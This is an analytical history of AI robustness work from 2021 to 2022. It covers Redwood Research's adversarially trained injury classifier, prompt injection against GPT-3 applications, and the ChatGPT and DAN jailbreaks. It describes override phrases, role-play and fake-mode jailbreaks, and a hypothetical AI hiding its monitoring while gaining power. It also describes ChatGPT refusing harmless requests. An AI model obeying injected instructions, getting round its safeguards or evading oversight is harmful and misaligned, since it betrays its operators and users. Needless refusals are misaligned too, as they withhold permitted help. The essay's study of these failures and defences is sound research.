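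These snippets fooled the classifier, but nobody showed that the whole system would have produced them. The researchers wrote both the prompt and the continuation, and a model trained on spy stories would hardly ever write that continuation on its own. Redwood Research's original goal was less demanding. It required only that nobody could find a prompt that gave the system a noticeable probability of describing an injury.

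The team dropped that restriction partly because contractors found more failures when they could write freely. Ziegler also told Filan that if a future generator were trying to cause harm, it would choose exactly the sentences its filter missed, so the filter should hold up against any sentence. That standard is sensible for the systems Redwood was worried about, but it is stricter than necessary for GPT-Neo.

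The other new result came from a test of how well the classifier had learned from the attacks. The researchers ran it on tool-assisted rewrites that they had kept out of training. Most of these contained injuries, but the classifier scored over 99% of them below 50%, meaning that it rated an injury as less likely than not.

This is consistent with the paper's finding that the final classifier caught nearly all the injuries in the same kind of rewrite, because the classifier only had to score a rewrite above 0.18% to catch it. Training had raised the scores of disguised injuries above that threshold, but almost never far enough for the classifier to treat an injury as likely. An attacker could therefore get the score back below the threshold with small changes.

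### Why the classifier still failed

Redwood's researchers offered several explanations. They had not tested any of them properly, but their own data bears on each.

The researchers thought that most of the training examples had been too mild. Contractors were told to make the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do this was to make the injury barely noticeable. Training on such examples would have done little to teach the classifier to recognise graphic injuries, such as exploding eyes. The labels support this explanation. Two people labelling the same snippet disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial test examples but only 0.4% of ordinary ones. Because of a mix-up with a supplier, labellers of the test set also couldn't answer "unsure", so many doubtful snippets counted as injuries.

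The same problem limits what the doubling from 13 to 26 minutes shows, because most of the failures found were borderline. Nobody timed searches for blatant failures before and after adversarial training, so the training may have made them much harder to find or no harder. The two blatant examples took longer than 26 minutes to find, but researchers found them rather than contractors, and there is no baseline time for comparison.

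Another explanation was that there had been too few rounds of retraining. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, and many contractors found a trick that worked and kept using it. With more frequent retraining, each trick would have stopped working sooner and the contractors would have had to find new ones. This is plausible, but the results don't show how much more retraining would have helped. If every further round doubled the time needed to find a failure, it would take seven more rounds to get from 26 minutes to more than a 40-hour week. The early doublings may also be the easiest, since they remove the most common mistakes.

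The researchers also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. Text edited word by word to lower a score often reads strangely, and a classifier can learn to flag strange text without getting better at recognising injuries. This would explain why attacks became harder while the failure rate on ordinary stories didn't change. It is probably not the whole explanation, because attacks without the tool also took twice as long, and training on the handwritten and paraphrased snippets slowed the tool-assisted attack before the classifier was trained on any of the tool's output.

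Finally, the models were small. About 4,900 rewrites may not be enough to teach a 304-million-parameter model much, and larger models generally need fewer examples. When one reader of the follow-up asked GPT-3 to go through the text about the exploding eyes step by step, it identified the injury. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the researcher had written the text to fool a different model. The more relevant test is how long it takes to fool the larger model with an attack designed for it. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better but to remain in "qualitatively the same situation", since even the best models of the time misunderstood many things that people understand. Much larger safeguard classifiers have since withstood attacks for far longer.

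Because the shortfall had so many possible causes, Redwood's researchers counted the project as neither a success nor a clean negative result. They concluded that nobody should expect to get robustness easily while making a lot of mistakes, but that better execution on a more suitable task might still work. That seems fair, since the experiment shows that about 6,000 known failures and a few rounds of training were not enough for this classifier, but provides much less evidence about what a hundred rounds would do. A company training a chatbot would face a harder problem, with thousands of kinds of harm instead of one and users who can attack the chatbot for months.

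### Failures of understanding and failures of intent

Redwood's researchers were also cautious because many of the failures were of the wrong kind, failures of understanding rather than intent. In a failure of understanding, a system does harm because it doesn't grasp what its output means. In a failure of intent, it understands the output but does harm anyway, because training has given it an aim its developers didn't want. Alexander's essay gives a simple example of a failure of understanding. A character must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the next sentence says only that the timer ran out. To reject that sentence, a classifier has to infer that the crate crushed her legs.

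In 2021, Redwood Research did not count an injury that the classifier missed as a failure if the generator hadn't recognised the injury either. To check, the researchers had a language model continue the story. In one snippet, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the text says only that they were successful. Smaller models continued as if nothing had happened to Fil, while the largest version of GPT-3 understood that something had. In another snippet, a man fires a gun at someone and it has "the effect that you'd expect". The generator's continuations implied that it had understood the injury, so the classifier's mistake counted as a failure.

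The researchers never settled how often a model's continuations had to mention an injury before they would say that the model had understood it. The figures in the final paper count every injury that people recognised, whether or not the model had understood it, so they mix failures of understanding with failures that happened despite understanding.

Ziegler told Filan that most AI failures at the time happened because the systems were "too dumb", and that these would become rarer as AI improved. Failures of intent would not necessarily become rarer, and they would become more dangerous. His example was a system that breaks into the data centre where it runs and makes the monitoring look normal while it gains power. No system would do that by accident, since it takes a long series of correct steps.

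In Redwood's task, by contrast, a classifier could fail simply by missing an implied injury, so a bigger model would have scored better without teaching researchers much about alignment. Ziegler wished that the team had trained against a wider definition of injury than the one it tested against, to leave a margin of safety. The follow-up suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator instead of filtering its output. A weak model would then almost never fail by chance, and a model that could describe an injury vividly should also be able to learn not to.

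The blatant failures don't fit this scheme well. A reader doesn't have to infer anything when a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier rejected plenty of explosions in ordinary action scenes. Astral Codex Ten describes several more such snippets. Most open with a tender scene and include a few words of extreme violence, and some then switch to a different kind of text, such as advertising spam. Alexander guessed that the classifier had so many other ways to categorise the passage that the violence hardly affected the score.

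He also drew the distinction differently, between an AI system too stupid to know that arsenic kills people and one that understands the world but has learned a different category from the one its trainers meant. If none of the training examples involved children, for instance, the second system might learn that only murdering adults is forbidden. The classifier's mistake about the exploding eyes looks more like a badly learned category than ignorance about death, though it is hard to be sure because nobody checked what else the classifier could work out about those passages. There is no sign that it recognised the injuries and deliberately let them through, so the project produced no evidence about failures of intent.

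Alexander's essay brought the project to a wider audience. He noticed that an author's note ("this is my first time writing a fan fiction") could pass the filter when nearly every continuation of a violent scene failed, and he described this as a workaround that the generator had discovered. But the classifier's scores never changed the generator, so it could not have discovered a workaround. It wrote author's notes because they are common in fan fiction, and the filter passed them because they don't describe anyone getting hurt.

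Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check, so it could run many rounds of attack and retraining without waiting for contractors. One suggested task was training a classifier to tell whether the brackets in a string of text balance. Alexander expected this work to produce more useful results.

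## September to November 2022: prompt injection

In September 2022, people on Twitter took over applications built on GPT-3 with a sentence or two of plain English. The attacks worked by getting the model to treat a user's text as an instruction, although the application had supplied that text as data. They could succeed without the model writing anything toxic. By comparison, Redwood's contractors, using a special tool, took about 26 minutes to get one description of an injury past the final classifier.

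### A translator that stopped translating

The data scientist Riley Goodside posted the best-known examples on Twitter on the night of 11 to 12 September, and Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, reproduced them the same day. In the first, the prompt is a request to translate the text that follows into French, and that text is an English sentence with an instruction to ignore the request and output a joke phrase instead. GPT-3 output the joke phrase, whereas a human translator would have translated the sentence.

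Goodside then tried to protect the translation prompt by adding a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, and that it must ignore them and continue translating. GPT-3 output the joke phrase again. Each example shows a single reply, so the examples prove that the flaw existed but don't show how common it was.

The flaw comes from the way developers built such applications. A developer writes an instruction $I$ once, and the program attaches each user's text $u$ to it. The model then computes

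$$P(X \mid I \oplus u)$$

where $X$ is the reply and $\oplus$ means joining two pieces of text. Suppose the joined text contains two instructions, and the second cancels the first. Perhaps the developer wrote both, in which case the model should obey the second. Or perhaps a stranger wrote the second, in which case the model should translate it. If the joined text is identical in both cases, so are the probabilities, and the model cannot behave correctly in both. A warning only makes $I$ longer. It may make the right reply more likely, but the model still has to guess from the wording where the developer's text ends.

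OpenAI's instruction-following models had learned to carry out the instructions in a prompt, but Goodside's prompts contained two instructions that conflicted. The InstructGPT experiments had not covered this case.

### From a private report to a hijacked Twitter bot

Preamble, an AI safety startup, had noticed the problem months earlier. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company emailed OpenAI about it on 3 May, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day, suggested ways to reduce the risk on 19 May, and kept the correspondence private until 22 September. This is the company's own account, and the confirmation of receipt doesn't show what OpenAI thought of the report. But *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), published by the security firm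 NCC Group in December, gave the same account, crediting Preamble's Jon Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with making the problem public.

Preamble had published a few days before Goodside did. In *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2022) wrote 40 attacks that told a model to disregard its instructions and put an item in the wrong category. Their evidence on GPT-3 was a single screenshot, in which the model rated the wrong category almost 14 percentage points more likely than the right one.

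Partly for budget reasons, "Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples" measured its attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are much smaller than GPT-3. The attacks worked 42.5% of the time on BERT and 67.5% on each of the others. These models fill in missing words and were not trained to follow instructions, so they may have chosen the wrong category simply because the attack mentioned it. The percentages are therefore poor evidence about GPT-3.

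The preprint also found that automatic quality checks could miss the attacks. BLEU, a standard measure of how much two texts overlap, gave the corrupted outputs an average score above 0.98 out of 1 for all three models. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving nearly all of its text the same.

Willison, a programmer, proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September. In *Why AI systems might never be secure*, Willison (2025) cites a later report in *The Economist* that he and others had coined it independently. He argued that prompt injection was a security flaw, not just an amusing trick, because companies were already building software by adding customers' text to a prompt. He also showed that an attacker could get GPT-3 to repeat the developer's prompt, which might be the most valuable part of a company's product.

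Three days later, Twitter users began using prompt injection against a bot run by Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs. The bot used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to tweets about remote work. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reported that a few people discovered they could redirect the bot, hundreds more tried it, and the bot shut down. Users got it to disclose its instructions, which were to respond "with a positive attitude towards remote work in the 'we' form". Others made it accuse a US senator of being a serial killer or, as Gizmodo reported, claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

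When one user asked for a threat against the president, the bot replied that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". GPT-3 had followed both the company's instruction and the user's, without giving the company's priority.

The damage in this case was mostly embarrassment. Willison told Ars Technica that the attack probably didn't matter if only the user who had caused the output saw it. Prompt injection became more dangerous from 2023, when developers began connecting models to private data and letting them take actions.

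### How the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

Willison chose the name because the attack resembles SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written program might look up a customer by pasting the name the customer typed into a command. Someone can then type a name that contains a quotation mark followed by a second command, such as one to delete a table. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the second command.

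Programmers prevent this with parameters. The program puts a placeholder in the command where the name belongs and supplies the name separately, so the database software treats everything in the name as data. A programmer can still forget to use parameters, but adding them always fixes the mistake.

Applications vulnerable to SQL injection and prompt injection both join trusted and untrusted text, but a database reads the result in the first case and a language model in the second. SQL has a formal grammar, and an attack depends on characters with a special role in it, so software can make those characters harmless. English has no character that marks the start of a command. *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) quotes a programmer called Glyph, who argued that fixes for older injection attacks work by correcting syntax errors, whereas a prompt injection contains no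 such error.

David C argued in 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a complete fix. He preferred to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone less privileged tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considered language models "inherently confusable" and so recommended limiting the harm that a successful attack could do.

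### Quoting, detectors and separate channels

People suggested remedies within days. Goodside proposed putting the user's text in quotation marks, using a strict data format called JSON, and showing the model the format of a correct answer. This stopped the original attack, and GPT-3 translated the sentence. Another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, then got around it with text that imitated a finished translation in the same format and followed it with a new instruction. GPT-3 had only learned what quotations usually look like, whereas a conventional program that reads JSON follows exact rules about where a quotation ends.

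Others suggested putting the developer's instruction after the user's text, so the model would read it last, or asking a second language model whether an attack had taken place. Willison objected in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) that each of these protections was often easy to defeat. A detector that itself followed instructions was especially vulnerable, because it had to read the attack to judge it. Marco Buono demonstrated this with an attack that also told the detector to report that nothing was wrong, which it did.

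A detector can be built so that it doesn't follow instructions in the text it checks. A commenter on Schneier on Security (2022), a blog about computer security, suggested that a detector might be easier to keep reliable if it could only output yes or no instead of sentences. But such a detector can still make ordinary mistakes. Redwood's classifier could only output a score, so nobody could instruct it to give a false answer, yet people kept finding text that it misjudged.

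Willison objected more broadly that nobody could prove such a detector worked. Even a language model's creators don't fully understand what it can do, so no amount of testing can rule out an attack phrased in a way nobody has thought of. A new version of the model might also interpret the same text differently, so the developer would have to start testing again.

He thought stopping 99% of attacks was not enough, because attackers would look for the other 1% and copy whatever worked, as people did with the remote-work bot.

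A stricter detector also blocks more innocent text. Willison pointed out that if a translation service rejected anything resembling an injection, it couldn't translate an article about prompt injection. Attacks may also be rare. If 1 input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will block about 100 harmless inputs for every attack it catches.

Willison's claim that more AI was the wrong approach holds for developers who need a guarantee. Detectors could still help developers who only need fewer incidents, and Willison accepted that stopping 95% of attacks might be good enough for some applications. He suggested having a person approve any especially dangerous action, and thought that some systems should perhaps not exist until someone found a robust solution.

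Willison said he would trust only a clear, enforced separation between instructions and untrusted text, similar to SQL parameters. OpenAI's edit model, `text-davinci-edit-001`, already seemed to offer this because it accepted an instruction and an input as separate parameters, but an instruction hidden in the input could still override the intended one. Separate fields don't prevent this if the model still treats the contents of both as possible instructions. Willison suspected that real separation was very hard to build, since the companies would otherwise have done it. By April 2023 he thought it might be impossible with the existing design of language models.

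Preamble had proposed separating instructions and data inside the model. Its *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* describes a scheme that labels tokens as trusted or untrusted. In a comment on Schneier on Security, Cefalu promoted the idea as a "Harvard Architecture Language Model", after a type of computer that stores its program and data in separate memories. Labels would give the model the information that $I \oplus u$ lacks, because the same sentence would look different depending on who had supplied it. However, the model would still have to learn from examples never to act on untrusted tokens, whereas a database's separation is built into its code. The learned behavior might fail on unfamiliar text.

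### How often the attacks worked

In November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) reported the first systematic measurements of two kinds of attack. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes an application output a chosen phrase instead of doing its job. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it output some or all of the developer's prompt. (Fábio Perez is not the Perez who led DeepMind's tests of Gopher.)

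"Ignore Previous Prompt" tested attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, for tasks such as correcting grammar. The program PromptInject assembled the attacks from interchangeable parts, including the wording of the instruction, a row of characters to separate it from the preceding text, and the phrase the model was supposed to output. Changing these parts showed how much each one affected the attack's success.

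Hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time on `text-davinci-002`, then OpenAI's most capable GPT-3 model, when the target phrase was a hateful sentence. Without a separator, the rate fell to 43.6%. Wording mattered much more for prompt leaking. Three versions of the instruction succeeded 2.9%, 12.1% and 23.6% of the time, so a developer who had tested only the first would have concluded that leaks were rare.

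Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen at New York University ran PromptInject on more models in 2022 and published the results in 2025 in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*. The table combines the hijacking rates from both studies, but the columns are not directly comparable because the studies used different mixes of attacks.

| Model | Perez and Ribeiro's test | New York University test |
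|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 13.8% | 26% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 29.5% | 31% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 23.8% | 18% |
| GPT-3 Davinci, version 1 | 30.5% | not tested |
| GPT-3 Davinci, version 2 | 58.6% | not tested |
| GPT-3 Davinci, version 3 | not tested | 24.3% |
| GPT-2 | not tested | 7.9% |
| Google's T5 | not tested | 8.6% |
| Meta's OPT | not tested | 45.7% |

Both studies concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable. There is good reason to expect this, because an attacker can only hijack a model that is able to follow an unexpected instruction. Sandoval and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 tended to write text related to the attack instruction without carrying it out. A system that can only translate would be even harder to redirect. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is too weak to follow anyone's instructions, which doesn't help a developer who wants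 it to follow one person's instructions and not another's.

The figures give weaker support for a link between size and vulnerability. Curie is larger than Babbage but was less vulnerable in both tests. In the New York University test, Davinci's rate was slightly below Ada's, although the paper describes Davinci as about four times as vulnerable. The largest jump in the earlier test was between two versions of Davinci, which suggests that differences in training mattered more than size. Small differences are also unreliable because, with 35 application prompts, each accounts for nearly 3 percentage points.

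OPT's high rate is harder to explain, since it was a base model not trained to follow instructions. The New York team counted an attack as successful if the output was similar enough to a reference text. A model that repeated part of its input might have passed that test without following any instruction.

### Harmful words and unauthorised instructions

Perez and Ribeiro also compared target phrases. The hijacking rate was 70.0% for a harmless phrase, 58.6% for the hateful sentence and 49.3% for one calling for mass killing. Training may have made the models somewhat reluctant to output violent or hateful text, but that reluctance depended on what the phrase meant, not on who had asked for it. When an attack with the harmless phrase succeeded, it took over the application just as completely.

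Earlier tests could not have revealed this because DeepMind's classifier and Perspective API scored only the words in a reply. Both would have passed a translator that output a harmless joke instead of a translation. In a later conversation with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison distinguished moderation, which keeps a model from saying bad things, from security, which keeps an attacker from making it do something its operator doesn't want. The toxicity tests had measured moderation, while the prompt injection results showed that the models could not reliably tell whose instructions to follow. A model could improve on every toxicity score without learning to do so.

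OpenAI had trained its models to follow instructions but not to rank them by author, so the results are weaker evidence about whether training could have taught models to do so. Sandoval and colleagues tried a simple version of that training. They put the user's text between two tags and fine-tuned three GPT-3 models on examples in which the correct answer treated everything between the tags as data. For instance, if the tagged text contained an order, a grammar checker was supposed to correct the order's grammar. The examples covered translation, grammar correction, summarisation and sentiment analysis.

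Hijacking fell to 0% from 26% on Ada, 31% on Babbage and 18% on Curie. Leaking was already rare and stayed at 2.86% on Ada. The team could not afford to fine-tune Davinci, so it did not test the defence on the largest model. The test attacks also came from PromptInject, which its creators had designed for applications without any such defence. The results therefore show that small models could learn to ignore a familiar kind of attack, but not how well they would have resisted someone who studied the tags and wrote attacks to get round them.

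## November and December 2022: ChatGPT jailbroken within a day

The GPT-3 applications that people hijacked in September ran on models with little training in refusing anything. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, had been trained to refuse, but users found several ways round its refusals by the end of the first day. OpenAI called it a research preview and expected modest interest. Willison quotes an account of the launch in which the highest staff bet on the number of first-week users was 100,000. OpenAI's president tweeted that ChatGPT had reached a million within five days.

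### Refusal training and a filter

ChatGPT was a model from the GPT-3.5 series that OpenAI had fine-tuned for conversation. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same RLHF method as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue.

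The main safety change from InstructGPT was that raters now wanted the model to decline some requests. Jan Leike told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the model had to write a refusal message when a user asked for something it was not supposed to do. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from human preferences. It had generalised from examples and rankings, as InstructGPT had when it learned to follow instructions.

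ChatGPT also had a classifier, OpenAI's Moderation API, which could warn about or block some kinds of unsafe text. According to OpenAI, it checked whether text was sexual, hateful or violent, or promoted self-harm. Those categories did not cover instructions for stealing a car, so refusal training was probably the only obstacle to many of the requests that people tried in the first week.

OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that the classifier would miss some unsafe text and flag some safe text. It asked users to report both kinds of error. It was particularly interested in harmful output that could occur in ordinary use, without anyone attacking the model.

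Leike said that before the launch everybody at OpenAI "sat down and tried to break the model", and that outside groups did the same. They found unwanted outputs, but Agarwal said GPT-3.5 produced all of these too, so the risk seemed acceptable for a research preview. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said the team's biggest concern was that the model made things up. The team's "limited evaluations" suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safer than other models. The evaluations were a reason to think the release would not make matters worse, but they did not show how long the refusals would last against people trying to get past them.

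One sample in the announcement compares ChatGPT with InstructGPT, which tended to accept false premises. When a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT described a happy visit. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then suggested pretending that the visit had happened. ChatGPT's answer is better, but many of the first jailbreaks worked by getting it to pretend in the same way.

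### How people got past the refusals

On 1 December, Vincent reported in The Verge (*OpenAI’s new chatbot can explain code and write sitcom scripts*) that ChatGPT refused direct questions about planning a murder or making napalm. Users could still get such information by asking it to play a film character. Others asked it to write a script showing how AI models should not answer these questions.

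Fiction and role-play were the most common approach. People asked for a scene, a poem or a dialogue in which someone explained the forbidden subject, or they told ChatGPT that it was acting. Ganguli and colleagues had found the same weakness in Anthropic's RLHF model a few months earlier. Instructions are just as usable when a fictional character recites them, so the approach suggests that ChatGPT's refusals depended more on whether a message looked like a request for help with a crime than on what the reply would contain.

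Not every fictional excuse worked, though. ChatGPT refused one user who wanted information to make a novel accurate, perhaps because the message still asked for the facts directly. Fictional jailbreaks are also hard to distinguish from legitimate requests, and a writing assistant that refused all crime fiction would be a poor one. Poetry remained effective long afterwards. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025) reports that researchers at Italy's Icaro Lab used poems to get past the safeguards of 25 models, with a success rate of 62%.

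A second approach was to tell ChatGPT that it was in a different mode, such as one in which its restrictions were off so that someone could improve its filters. Users could not actually change any setting, but ChatGPT received the claim as text, like all its other input, and often continued as if it were true. Some people used this method to get ChatGPT to act as if it could browse the web. It had correctly said that it could not, but after the false claim it stopped refusing to look things up and invented the contents of web pages.

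People also changed the apparent purpose of a request. For example, the script about how an AI should not respond presents harmful text as a warning. Simon Willison suggested imagining an "opposites world" and asking what a truly good character would do there. ChatGPT seems to have treated a good stated purpose as a reason to comply, even when the purpose did not change the information.

On 4 December, Willison (2022) turned jailbreaking ChatGPT into a contest in *A new AI game*. The player first had to ask ChatGPT for ideas for crimes, which it refused to give, and then persuade it to provide them. He found that opening with the direct request made the model significantly harder to trick for the rest of the conversation. Once it started to comply, he could ask for progressively worse ideas. Similarly, in DeepMind's earlier tests of Gopher, each offensive reply made the next more likely.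 A refusal rate for single questions would describe ChatGPT's behaviour poorly, because its answers depended on the preceding conversation.

### Patches in the first week

The AI Incident Database's *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*, an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, is dated 30 November 2022 and collects 11 reports. In one of them, a user retested the known methods of bypassing the filters on 5 December, mostly by trying to find out how to hot-wire a car. When the user asked plainly, ChatGPT replied that this was illegal and could be dangerous.

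| Approach | Result on 5 December |
|---|---|
| Briefly telling ChatGPT to enter an unrestricted mode | Refused, though it had worked on 4 December |
| A longer description of a special mode | Worked |
| Asking for a poem, rap, dialogue or computer code | Worked, but not every time |
| Reminding ChatGPT of the task after it refused | Worked |
| Telling ChatGPT to ignore its content filter | Refused once; worked once, after repeated reminders |
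| Making a false statement for ChatGPT to correct | No apparent benefit |

ChatGPT refused the short version, replying that it could not enter any mode except its default one. The longer version worked, so this was untrue, at least in the sense that mattered to the user. Whatever had changed since the day before blocked only one wording of the idea.

It is hard to be certain that OpenAI had patched anything in particular. Several users noticed in the first days that exact copies of earlier jailbreaks no longer worked, which suggests a change. But ChatGPT's replies were partly random, and OpenAI warned in its announcement that the same prompt could produce different results on different attempts. If a jailbreak works half the time, three attempts in a row will all fail one time in eight, even if the model hasn't changed. Some users got past refusals just by pressing the button for a new reply.

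The first update listed in OpenAI's release notes is dated 15 December, and its entry does not mention jailbreaks. Users could not tell whether a refusal that appeared overnight came from new training, a different hidden prompt or a stricter classifier. Agarwal later said that OpenAI reviewed the worst examples in the weeks after launch and added jailbreaks to its training and testing data.

### DAN and its successors

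The cycle continued into 2023 with DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Reddit users had ChatGPT play DAN, supposedly another AI model free of OpenAI's rules. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* described how users wrote a new version each time the old one stopped working. DAN 5.0 appeared on 4 February, and DAN 6.0 and a simpler variant followed on 7 February.

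Version 5.0 of the prompt added a threat that the persona would lose points whenever it refused and cease to exist when it ran out. The prompt's creator thought this could frighten ChatGPT into saying almost anything. The threat may instead have worked by changing the story ChatGPT was continuing, which made another refusal less likely.

By 7 February OpenAI appeared to have added more filters, though the company declined to comment. When a Vice reporter tried the persona, ChatGPT accepted the role but would not say the worst word DAN knew or reveal a government secret, "even as DAN". ChatGPT presumably had no secrets to reveal, so only its refusal to say the word suggests that a persona no longer switched off all of the safety training.

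The creator of DAN 6.0 jailbroke ChatGPT to expose what he saw as its political bias, help programmers find its faults, and show that restrictions were usually easy to get around.

By then, OpenAI was automating part of the search for attacks. Heaven reported that the company had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. This combined the automated attacks that DeepMind had tried on Gopher with the retraining that Redwood had tried on its classifier. Leike was "very optimistic" that such training could make jailbreaking a lot harder, but was not sure the problem would ever go away. There was some progress by April, when Fortune (2023) reported that one persona prompt worked only occasionally on GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5. OpenAI also said that it would warn, suspend or ban users who persistently broke its rules.

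### Refusals of harmless requests

ChatGPT also refused requests it could safely have fulfilled. It told one user that it couldn't play chess. Another user asked for average gemstone prices and received a standard disclaimer about lacking the information, then got a full table by telling ChatGPT to act as a gemstone trader. Role-play also worked as a jailbreak for harmful requests.

Some of this probably came from raters' preferences. Leike said that OpenAI had not deliberately made ChatGPT introduce itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. Raters had ranked this introduction highly. OpenAI's announcement listed overuse of the phrase as a fault and partly blamed over-optimisation, the problem that had led Anthropic's early models to recommend therapy to anyone who sounded unhappy.

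The 15 December update made ChatGPT "less likely to refuse to answer questions", according to OpenAI's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022) suggested OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the model on feedback from its first users. OpenAI did not publish refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, so outsiders could not tell whether the update had only corrected mistaken refusals or also let more harmful requests through.

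### What the screenshots were worth

Nearly all the evidence from these weeks consists of screenshots and anecdotes, and people had much more reason to post a success than a failure. If users make $N$ attempts, a share $p$ succeed, and users post a share $s$ of the successes, the number of published jailbreaks is

$$N \times p \times s$$

If users posted half of their successes, a thousand published jailbreaks could have come from 10,000 attempts with a 20% success rate or from a million attempts with a 0.2% rate. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many attempts users had made. The user who retested the methods gave a count for only one method, getting ChatGPT to print its hidden prompt, which worked in five of six attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 36% to over 99%.

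The screenshots also make the harm look greater than it was. Much of the material was silly or already easy to find, and readers doubted whether some of the instructions would work. Some "jailbreaks" were unnecessary. When the retester asked ChatGPT directly for information that someone else had obtained with false statements, the answer was, if anything, more detailed. The Incident Database entry mixes jailbreaks with complaints about biased answers, and four of its 11 reports date from 2023. It also includes serious cases, such as a Vice report that sexual role-play had led ChatGPT to describe the abuse of children. Heaven mentions malware for stealing credit card numbers.

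Some observers thought the safeguards worked fairly well. The legal and security publication Lawfare found that ChatGPT put up "some real friction" when users tried to make it write bigoted material. Vincent considered it a huge improvement on earlier systems such as Microsoft's Tay. These judgements are compatible with the jailbreaks. As Agarwal put it, ChatGPT was very good at refusing bad requests, but it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got round the refusals.

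The anecdotes are better evidence about worst-case reliability than about average behaviour. ChatGPT would refuse a plain question and then answer the same question inside a story. Other users could repeat this, which shows that the story made a difference. The same few framings worked for subjects as different as drugs, weapons and car theft, so OpenAI could not have fixed the problem just by adding a missing subject to the training data.

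The first success within a day is weak evidence that jailbreaking was easy for an individual, because a large crowd can quickly find something that is difficult for each person. If one person needed 1,000 hours on average to find a jailbreak, 50,000 people searching for an hour each would still be expected to find about 50. The low level of skill required is stronger evidence. People succeeded with a few sentences of ordinary English, without access to the model's weights or any special software, and Willison could treat the search as a party game. What a crowd can find still matters for a public product, because users can copy one another's discoveries.

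## December 2022 and after: what the failures were taken to show

Within days, people who wrote about AI risk began arguing over whether the ChatGPT jailbreaks showed that OpenAI couldn't control its own model, and what that would mean for more dangerous systems. Nobody disputed that the jailbreaks worked.

### The case that OpenAI had lost control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought OpenAI had probably believed it was trying hard to take precautions. In his view, ChatGPT's safeguards failed within a day of its public release because nobody at the company was "really creative about breaking stuff", let alone as creative as the whole internet.

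Yudkowsky also guessed at a mechanism. To predict internet text, a network has to learn general abilities that many parts of it use. If developers then train it not to use one of them, learning a narrow patch is much simpler than removing the ability, so training probably finds the patch first. A request for a poem about hot-wiring a car may then bypass the patch. He admitted that nobody could see inside networks in enough detail to check this. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed a related explanation, that safety training fails to carry over to some inputs the model can handle.

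In a December 2022 essay, Scott Alexander argued that OpenAI had applied the best alignment techniques it knew to a problem it cared about, and users had still got round them. He added that RLHF could teach a model the wrong lesson even when it worked. Raters want replies that are helpful, true and inoffensive, and sometimes no reply is all three. In one of his examples, ChatGPT avoided the true statement that men are taller than women on average, apparently because it might sound offensive. He expected punishing unhelpful answers to produce more false ones, and punishing false answers to produce more offensive ones.

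Alexander's last complaint was that a smart enough AI could behave well during training and misbehave later. The jailbreaks were no evidence of this, and he thought ChatGPT was too dumb to do it. He concluded that the leading AI companies did not know how to control their AIs, and that this should worry even people who didn't care whether a chatbot said something racist.

Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its immediate publicity problem. He reasoned from Redwood's result that training on about 6,000 failures had halved the rate at which people found new ones. (He later described this as halving the failure rate, which is wrong because the rate on ordinary stories did not measurably change.) If every further 6,000 examples halved the rate again, 60,000 would cut it about a thousandfold, and OpenAI could afford to collect that many. But the rate would never reach zero, and Alexander thought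 the strategy would fail once a single mistake could be disastrous.

Willison also doubted that anyone could block these workarounds, since jailbreaking was easy "the moment you apply human imagination to the problem". He credited OpenAI for its efforts, because his party game would not have worked if ChatGPT had never refused.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments on a post that collected the release-day jailbreaks. He thought Yudkowsky's remark showed a poor understanding of what was going on. He was fairly confident that OpenAI's staff knew about the attacks, because they were not hard to find and the company's announcement had warned that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions.

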